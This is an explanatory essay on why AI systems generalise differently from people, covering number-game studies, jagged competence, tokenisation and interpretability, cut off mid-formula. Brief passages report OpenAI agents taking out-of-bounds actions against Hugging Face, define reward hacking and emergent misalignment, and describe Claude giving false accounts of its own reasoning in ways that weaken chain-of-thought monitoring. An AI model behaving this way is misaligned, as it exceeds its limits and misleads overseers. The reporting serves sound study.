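# How differences between human and machine learning lead to unforeseen AI behaviour

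## How do people and AI systems differ in design, training and learning?

Most AI systems in use today learned abilities such as translating a sentence or recognising a face from a very large number of examples. Their programmers wrote the learning procedure, not the rules for each task. These systems often apply what they have learned to new cases roughly as a person would, which is natural to expect because people learn from examples too. Sometimes they do something else, and the result is unforeseen behaviour, which is behaviour, good or bad, that the designers neither intended nor predicted. Some of it arises because AI systems differ from people in their design, their training and how they continue to learn.

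The British mathematician Turing (1950) linked learning to surprise when he answered an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He proposed a machine that starts out as something like a child's mind, mostly blank, and is then educated. Its "teacher will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", he wrote, though the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The programmer can work out that answer from the code, but the maker of a learning machine loses this advantage and is in more or less the same position as an outsider.

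Ten years later the American mathematician Wiener (1960) described an actual case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Programs for playing checkers (draughts) scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. The learning version occasionally stopped playing, went over the record of past games and changed the weights to ones that better matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that Wiener called "quite unforeseen". He concluded that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He warned that a machine that learned from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points but sacrifice national survival.

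### How developers make a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is built around a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its own numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network does. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's parts, how they connect and how information passes through them. Wiener's checkers player had a few weights, each standing for something a human player would recognise. A large language model has billions, with nothing to indicate what each one stands for.

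The model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given any stretch of text, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Training starts with pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. At each position the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that really follows, and works out a penalty, the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the right token received. Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5 it would have been about 0.7. The method for bringing it down is gradient descent. Calculus yields a slope for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little,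 and the program moves each weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The system repeats this process on more text an enormous number of times. No engineer picks the value of any weight. For this reason, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in the essay *An Alien Mind*, and calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

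A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which makes behaviour that scores well on a reward signal more likely. Much recent work rewards a model for reaching the right answer to a hard problem after writing reasoning text, called a chain of thought.

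Turing had already described learning by reward and punishment, and he pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, and suggested a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Pretraining now plays a somewhat similar role. The model can already handle language and much else before the rewards begin, so a signal that carries fairly little information can favour some of its existing abilities over others.

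### People and models side by side

Turing listed three sources of an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and experience other than education. A comparison of people with today's language models has three similar parts.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A brain full of feedback loops, in a body that senses, moves and gets hungry | A layered network that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one; many models also take in images |
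| Training | Evolution over very many generations, then upbringing and life in a society | Prediction of text, then chosen examples, then rewards |
| Learning mode | Continual, active and social; the learner has a say in what to learn next | Separate phases that engineers plan and run, after which the weights stay as they are |

The table includes the body because it affects what there is to learn, and when. Babies are short-sighted and their muscles move in groups. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) report in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that scientists commonly see these limits as a kind of curriculum that gives the infant less to sort out at first. A language model has no such curriculum unless engineers build one.

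People and AI systems overlap more in training than the table suggests. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability with monkeys. They lose the ability to distinguish speech sounds in foreign languages in much the same way. This kind of learning looks much like pretraining, since it extracts regularities from whatever comes in. Learning to walk looks more like reinforcement learning. Babies roll, crawl, wobble and keep what works, rather than starting by copying the adults around them.

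Dupoux and colleagues argue that children, unlike AI systems, switch between ways of learning on their own. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it, follow a parent's instructions, or sit back and imagine what it might do. In AI, each of these is a separate technique with its own data, and human experts decide when to use each one. The three researchers propose a different design, so they have a reason to draw the contrast sharply. Their statement that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use is true of the weights, but it leaves out in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without changing its weights. For example, a model can follow a rule that a user explained two paragraphs earlier, but only while that text remains in its input.

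Language models also learn from far more language than people do. Turing supposed, as a first approximation, that a machine would need about as much education as a child. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on child-sized amounts of text, set its upper limit at 100 million words, on the estimate that a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than that. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is on average a little shorter than a word, so this is about a hundred thousand times the BabyLM limit. Counting words leaves out what a child learns from seeing, touching and being corrected. Still, a learner that needs so much more text to become fluent probably learns somewhat differently from a child, and there is no strong reason to expect it to end up with the same habits.

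### Many rules fit the same examples

These differences matter mainly because examples don't settle what a learner should conclude from them. The number game, a small experiment that Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, shows why. A computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 that all belong to a hidden concept. The player sees a few of them and judges which other numbers belong.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn from the numbers from 1 to 100. Most people think of powers of two, but the examples also fit the even numbers, the numbers from 2 to 64, and the set containing only these four. In fact, they fit any set that includes them. Each of the other 96 numbers can be included or left out, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible sets, or about 8 followed by 28 zeros. Even a single number fits many rules. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) lists these for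 64: it is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube, divisible by 4 and 8, a power of 2, 4 and 8, and a number ending in 4.

A learner's generalisation is how it handles cases outside its training. Several rules can fit the same training examples, and the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others, determines how it generalises. The word "bias" is slightly misleading, because a learner without one could not generalise at all.

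The standard model of how people play the game makes their bias explicit. It weighs every candidate concept *h* against the examples *X* by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the chance of seeing these examples if *h* were the concept. There are six powers of two up to 100 (leaving out 1) and fifty even numbers. If the program draws at random from its concept, four particular draws have a chance of (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, under "powers of two" and (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000, under "even numbers". The examples are therefore about 4,800 times more likely under the smaller concept. This advantage for smaller concepts is called the size principle. It matches intuition, since drawing only powers of two would be an odd coincidence if the program were drawing from all the even numbers.

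Likelihood alone, however, favours concepts that nobody guesses. Compared with "powers of two", "powers of two except 32" scores about twice as well because it has only five members, and the set of just the four examples scores five times as well. The second factor, the prior P(*h*), keeps these concepts out. It measures how plausible each concept was before any number appeared. People's priors come from school and from whatever evolution built in. Finally, the model judges a new number by averaging over all the concepts, weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the most probable one.

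People's answers roughly follow this pattern. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), people who have seen only 16 give 64 about an even chance of belonging. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rate powers of two as almost certain, give some chance to other even numbers such as 24, and think odd numbers such as 23 extremely unlikely. The fit is not perfect, and *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) improved it by training a neural network to copy a version of the model with 5,084 candidate concepts, then fine-tuning the network. The fine-tuned network predicted people's answers clearly better than the original model did, partly by giving more influence to simple ideas such as "odd numbers" or "numbers with the same last digit".

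### How a language model played the game

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, put o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of 2024, through the game. They used 255 sets of one to four examples, asked about every number from 1 to 100 for each set, and ran everything ten times. For comparison they took existing answers from people. (*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for how well models simulate human answers, puts the participants in that data set at 575, all from the United States.)

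The clearest difference came with a single example. Shown only the number 15, people gave some weight to nearby numbers and some to multiples of five, while the model mostly stuck to 15. With two examples close together, people's ratings fell gradually with distance, but the model showed little of this pattern. With two examples far apart, or with three, both people and the model found mathematical rules. By four examples, the model matched the Bayesian model's predictions about as closely as people did.

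To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and checked which reduced version came closest to people's answers and which to o1-mini's. Their measure runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap. The full model scored 0.36 against people and 0.56 against o1-mini. A version with no prior and no averaging, which simply picks the concept with the highest likelihood, was much further from people (0.66) but closer to o1-mini (0.42). Such a learner would get stuck after the single example 15, because the candidate concepts include every interval of whole numbers, down to intervals one number long. The interval that contains only 15 makes the example certain, so no other concept can have a higher likelihood. A second number rules that interval out.

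People in the study also relied heavily on mathematical rules. On a scale where 1 means only rules and no intervals, the best fit was 0.9 for people and 1 for the model. This gap is fairly small, so the behaviour after one example is stronger evidence for the study's main contrast between flexible humans and rule-bound machines. However, that evidence comes from an old model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalised even less, but they are about as old, and a current system might well do better.

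Broader evidence from newer models suggests that they still answer somewhat differently from people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models, with release dates up to April 2026, on 258 experiments from cognitive science. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 93%. A low score means that someone who predicts a model's answer by asking what a person would say will often be wrong. It is not evidence that the model is unintelligent, because the experiments measure similarity to people, mostly on questions of everyday judgement, many of which have no correct answer.

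### When the learner picks another rule

In every phase of training, as in the number game, what the system learns from can fit more than one rule. If all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, the photographs fit both "this is a cow" and "this is grass". A system that relies on the grass has found a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the training data but is not the one the designer meant it to use. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a score instead of examples, and it may find a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Fine-tuning on one narrow task can fit both a narrow lesson ("do this here") and a much wider one. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, the narrow training brings out harmful behaviour across many subjects.

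In all of these cases, the problem can go unnoticed for a long time. Someone who tests a player of the number game only on 4 and 32 will not find out whether the player has learned "powers of two" or "even numbers", because both rules include those numbers. Testing 24 would tell them, since it is even but not a power of two. A wrong rule shows up when the cases in use differ from the cases in training, which is called a distribution shift. Wiener noticed an early example in the checkers programs, which played the end game clumsily because they kept using a single strategy that suited a full board but not one with few pieces left.

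Pachocki applies the same idea to morals. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process from human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would. His example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected the boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of bounds and against the spirit of what their training had taught them in other settings. Most people who had sincerely accepted the rule against manipulation would have seen that the same principle applied to the other actions.

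The argument is only that AI systems have a different origin from people, so we cannot assume they will generalise as people do. A different origin could still lead to a similar outcome. Bats and birds both fly despite their different origins, and a network trained on enough human text might come to generalise much as the people who wrote it do. Pachocki's access to results inside OpenAI gives his opinion weight, but it is hard to assess because outsiders cannot check those results.

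It would be easy to go from here to the opposite mistake, and to put every odd thing an AI system does down to its being alien. Software has bugs, instructions are vague, and people do strange things as well. A surprise is due to a difference between human and machine learning only if the following hold:

- Someone has identified the mechanism, meaning the particular feature of architecture, training or learning mode that produces the behaviour.
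- Changing that feature changes the behaviour. Otherwise the two may merely occur together.
- People in a like position act otherwise. Pupils who face a badly made exam also learn to pass the exam, and where people and machines respond alike, the cause lies in the situation.

The number game study does compare o1-mini with people, who saw the same examples and answered differently. But the proposed mechanism is only a plausible guess, because a formula that fits a model's answers need not describe the computation inside it. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that the model may have limited memory for rival concepts, but they say this still needs study. They did not test whether changing something in the model would make it generalise from one example. An easy way to try this is with a prompt that leads the model to consider several concepts before it answers, and *On Language Models' Sensitivity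 to Suspicious Coincidences* proposes two such prompts.

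## Why do people misjudge where an AI system will fail?

A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation rarely checks that the pupil can add fractions, because someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones of the same kind. People's abilities are correlated in this way because harder skills build on easier ones and most people learn them in roughly the same order. The teacher's assumption can be wrong for an AI system, which may have learned the harder skill by a different route and may find different things hard.

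The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, wrote the inference down as a model. Each person has one level of ability, θ, and each task has one level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. Standardised tests use formulas of this type, and the simplest is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

Suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be strong (θ = 2) or weak (θ = 0), and the teacher has an easy problem (δ = −1) and a hard one (δ = 2). A strong pupil solves the easy problem 95% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time. A weak pupil solves them 73% and 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, success on the hard problem raises the chance that the pupil is strong from 50% to 81%, but success on the easy one raises it only to 57%. Failure on the hard problem lowers the chance to 36%, and failure on the easy one lowers it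 to 15%.

People judge AI systems in a similar way, and are especially harsh about failures that look easy to avoid. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more than that.

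To test whether the inference holds for a language model, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but the questions that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Other participants then predicted the results. Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, but they overestimated its performance on questions that were easy for people and underestimated it on those that were hard for people. Their predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in people's performance, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. Part of this difference may be unpredictable noise, because ChatGPT does not always give the same answer twice.

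### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit across many more subjects. They defined the human generalisation function, b(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as how strongly a person who has seen model *f* answer question *x′* believes, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it will answer another question *x* correctly.

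In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, since knowing that a model can answer a question about a sitcom doesn't help predict whether it can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to look for pairs that would change people's estimates, and improved it after each stage of the survey. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

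These judgements were fairly predictable. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would revise their estimate, based on the two questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right and 50% for guessing. BERT also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

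A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus concludes that it can do all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

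To look for this effect in real models, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight language models, then compared those estimates with the models' answers. The score was the belief *b* if a model's answer was right and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong, so a larger α puts more weight on misplaced confidence. Each α corresponds to a user who hands over a question only when their belief is at least α/(1 + α). With scores rescaled so that 1 was the best possible result, GPT-4 came first for a user with a 50% threshold, at 0.569, but last for a user with a 99% threshold, at 0.379.

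At the 99% threshold, however, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from estimated beliefs, so they are better evidence that GPT-4 lost its lead than that it was the worst model. The score at this threshold depends mostly on wrong answers, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong.

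### Predicting a moon landing

People also misjudge AI systems they can watch at work. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this with lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The 119 students in the study first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully only about one time in ten. They then watched the first 50 to 75% of recorded landing attempts, 20 by a neural network and 20 by a human operator, and guessed whether each would succeed. They were paid for correct guesses but got no feedback while guessing.

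The researchers picked recordings in which the network and the person succeeded equally often. But people usually steadied the craft above the landing pad and then brought it down, whereas the network, trained by reinforcement learning, tended to fly outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, which nobody had told it to do.

Participants correctly predicted the outcome of about 68% of the person's landings and about 59% of the network's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, always guessing "success" would have been slightly more accurate for the network than the participants' predictions were. The gap was much the same for participants who did not know who was flying, so it probably came from the network's unfamiliar way of flying rather than from participants' ideas about AI in general.

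The participants didn't notice the gap. When asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for the network as for the person. Those who had landed more often themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. The experiment covered one unfamiliar game and one network, and feedback might have helped. But someone who supervises an AI system has little reason to take extra care if they don't know that its failures are harder to foresee than a person's.

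### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the expectation that larger models stop making mistakes on easy questions first. They used 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers estimated how likely an average person was to fail each question, and they worded each task in 15 ways.

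Larger models got more answers right, and questions that people found harder were generally harder for the models too. This differs from what Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues' questions covered a much wider range of difficulty. Their additions, for example, had numbers of up to 100 digits. But they found almost no level of difficulty, however low, at which a model could be relied on. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and did not clearly improve on the easy ones. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model got 60% of the answers right.

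The wrong answers also became harder to spot. Early models often responded with something that wasn't an answer, so users could see that the model had failed. Later models, fine-tuned to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a separate study, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions. Easy additions and many anagrams were exceptions, because they are quick to check.

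All of these are old models, and the study left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, but these anecdotes don't give a failure rate. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) is more encouraging. When GPT-4 could solve a hard problem, it could also solve an easier one of the same type 92.2% of the time, so the teacher's inference was usually right, though still wrong about one time in thirteen.

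### Uneven ability in newer models

Researchers often call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users must find out where it is reliable.

Reasoning models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

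The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third. Subtracting 1 and adding 2 change a number's remainder after division by 3 in the same way, so all three remainders shift equally. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If only one colour were left, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would be equal. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it worked through remainders and never used the pairing.

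Every model did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easy versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%. The older GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%. Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings, with football fans in place of chameleons, and every model improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%. This suggests the models had partly been repeating memorised solutions, though a person who half remembers the original puzzle might make the same mistake. Even before the rewriting, o3 did about as well on these 64 easy puzzles as on their originals, so the problem was already shrinking in the best models of 2025.

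The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes coding models that often failed to write a working chess app because they produced invalid endgames. It concedes that developers may soon fix this fault, but argues that predicting which tasks models fail at will still be hard. It also reports that Anthropic's model Mythos completes about half of tasks that would take a person 16 hours. If we make the simplifying assumption that the risk of failure is the same for every hour of work, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/16). That is 96% for a one-hour task, and at least 99% only for tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Most people would trust a colleague who had finished a two-day project to do a one-hour job, and would not expect them to fail one time in 25.

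An AI system's ability can be jagged because it has learned only part of a skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traced this in a small network trained on a task that depends on a simpler one. The network learned the parts of the simpler task that the main task needed, while other parts became harder to detect inside it. Its predictions were nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, but it failed on some inputs that the researchers had constructed. Partial learning of the simpler task explained some but not all of these failures.

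The gap between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is wider for robots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even as scores on software tasks rise sharply. The robots and the software are different systems, so the figure is mainly a reason not to judge "AI" as if it were a single worker.

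### Are AI mistakes a different kind of mistake?

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human mistakes usually come at the edge of what someone knows. They cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also increase with tiredness, and people tend to know when they are out of their depth and admit it. Society has built its safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers and hospitals count the instruments after an operation.

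Schneier and Sanders say that a language model makes mistakes at seemingly random points and is as confident when wrong as when right. It might fail at calculus or propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that wants its advice must therefore check both that the model understands profit and that it "won't forget what money is". Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes. They also suggest adding checks that would annoy a person, such as asking the same question many times in different words and combining the answers.

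They are right that the old safeguards may miss such errors, but the errors only seem random. Zhou and colleagues found that models' errors become more common as questions get harder for people. Errors on altered puzzles cluster around famous puzzles, though they will look random to a user who doesn't know what a model has memorised.

People also make odd mistakes. Schneier and Sanders note that small changes in wording can sway people's answers in opinion polls, much as they sway a model's answers, and that some tricks for getting a model to break its rules resemble those that scammers use on people. People are also hard to predict. In the lunar lander experiment, participants were wrong about nearly a third of the human landings.

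Users get better at judging an AI system's accuracy with experience, but some error remains. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate, after each set, how many a partner had got right. The partner was either another person or a language model chosen to be about equally accurate. Without feedback, participants expected the AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and the human partner by 0.8. With feedback, their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

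Participants were slower to learn what the AI partner was good at. The questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Participants expected an AI's abilities in these topics to be more closely correlated than a person's, but the correlations were about equal. In the last round, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. The experiment lasted only sixteen sets, and someone who works with one model for months may learn its weak spots much better, at least until the developer replaces it.

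## What unexpected behaviour comes from the architecture?

Some of a model's weak spots follow from its architecture, so someone who knows the architecture can guess roughly where they will be. Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position with information from earlier positions, then does a small calculation on each list separately. The top of the stack gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

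### Why counting letters was hard

Before the model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens. To make a tokeniser, developers usually start with single characters and have a program repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, until there are perhaps 100,000 different tokens. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones as several. OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" when the word is at the start of a text.

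The model receives only a code number for each piece, and nothing in the code for "berry" shows that it contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned the spelling of each piece from other text, recall one r for "str", none for "aw" and two for "berry", and add them up. Writers rarely spell words out, because their readers can see the letters. Models up to about 2024 often answered "two". This looked absurd from a system that could write a decent essay, but a fairer comparison is with a person who has only ever heard the word.

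If the user types a word with spaces between the letters, each letter gets its own token and counting them becomes easier. Current reasoning models usually write the letters out one by one before counting, or run a line of code, without being asked. They mostly get ordinary words right, though a model that answers immediately can still miscount. Tokens are not the only cause of miscounting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 also counted better when the right answer was a number that is common in text.

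Tokenisation also makes arithmetic harder. GPT-4's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Adding an 8 to the end changes the last token to 78. The first two tokens stay the same, but their digits now stand for ten times as much. People avoid this problem by lining numbers up from the right.

### A fixed number of layers for each token

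A person takes longer over a harder multiplication, but a transformer can't do this within a single token, because each token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is 2 × 3 or 347 × 86.

Working out 347 × 86 by the school method takes a chain of small steps, and many of them need the result of the one before. For example, 7 × 6 is 42, so the 4 is carried into the next step, where 4 × 6 plus 4 makes 28. A model that answers without writing out the steps also has to give the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on all the others. For instance, 347 × 86 is 29,842 and 347 × 87 is 30,189, so raising the last digit of one factor by 1 changes the first digit of the answer from 2 to 3.

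Suppose that each layer can do one step that depends on the layer below. A model with 80 layers can then do at most 80 such steps in a row before it has to produce a token. It can't complete a chain of 200 steps before then unless there is a shorter way to reach the answer. For multiplication there is, since a wide enough network could in principle multiply long numbers in a few layers by working on many parts at once, but training doesn't reliably find such methods. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, cite experiments in which other researchers trained transformers specifically on addition or multiplication. The networks improved a great deal but never became perfect on numbers longer than those in their training.

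Written reasoning gets around the limit on sequential steps because each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer. Once the model has written "347 × 6 = 2,082", it can read 2,082 and use all its layers for the next step. In a model with 80 layers, fifty written tokens allow up to 80 × 50 = 4,000 sequential steps.

György and colleagues tested the effect on small logic problems. Each problem gave rules such as "if frail then grumpy", facts such as "frail", and a question such as "grumpy?". Earlier researchers had found that a transformer trained to answer at once became nearly perfect on problems generated by one program but was less accurate on problems generated by another, although the logic was the same. György and colleagues instead trained a model to write down each new fact as it derived it. It got 100% of problems right from the program used in training and 99.9% from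 the other program.

Most people would need paper for 347 × 86 as well, but a person can also keep thinking silently for as long as the problem needs, while a standard transformer has to write something down to get more steps. Writing doesn't always help. Ku and colleagues describe tasks in which reasoning in words made both people and models worse, including recognising a face among others that fit the same description. Since both got worse, the cause there is probably the task.

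### How a model adds 36 and 59

A transformer does many calculations at the same time within each layer, and it may solve a problem in a way that no school teaches. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's researchers followed a sum through one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for patterns of activity that represented something recognisable, which they call features, and traced which features activated which others.

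For 36 + 59, the model used separate paths that ran in parallel:

- On one path, the model estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 set off a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the other, it worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 set off a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. There was no carrying.

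The researchers also checked that these features affected the model's output. The "6 plus 9" feature turned up in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a list of references where the model could predict a journal's year from its volume number. When they swapped it for a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as a kind of helix. In simplified form, this is like a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn, where a step's height gives the size of a number and its direction gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a "Clock" method, much as a clock hand moves from one hour to another. On a ten-hour dial, moving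 forward 9 hours from 6 leads to 5.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Tracing the model's internal computation found no sign of this method. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such a guide. A model trained on human text learns to give human explanations whether or not they describe its own computation.

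A model's wrong account of its method matters most to someone who uses it to predict the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. If the model takes the number nearest its estimate that has the right last digit, an estimate below 90 would also give 85, but one above 100 would give 105, which nobody gets by forgetting to carry. So a model's description of its method is evidence about how people describe the task, but only weak evidence about the model, whether or not its answer is correct.

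Later steps can use the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so some developers hope to monitor it. But this reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate steps it wrote were active inside it. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. These findings come from small case studies of an older model. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

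Processing several objects in parallel can also lead a model to mix up their features. Ku and colleagues report that models that take in images sometimes describe a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. This happens more often when the objects share more features. People make the same mistake when they have to take in several objects at once, but with more time they can look at them one by one.

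### Copies that share the same flaws

Thousands of copies of one model can work at the same time, all with the same weights. Nothing like this is possible with people. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital still have different brains and different experience, so a second opinion often catches what the first doctor missed. A second copy of a model will probably miss it too. Copies don't always give identical answers, since the system usually picks tokens partly at random, but whatever is wrong in the weights is wrong in every copy. (The good side is that a fault found in one copy is a warning about all of them, and one update can correct them all.)

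An obvious precaution is to ask a different model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this helps when models act as judges of which of two answers is better. They calculated the correlation ρ between the judges' errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. A standard formula then converts *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

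effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

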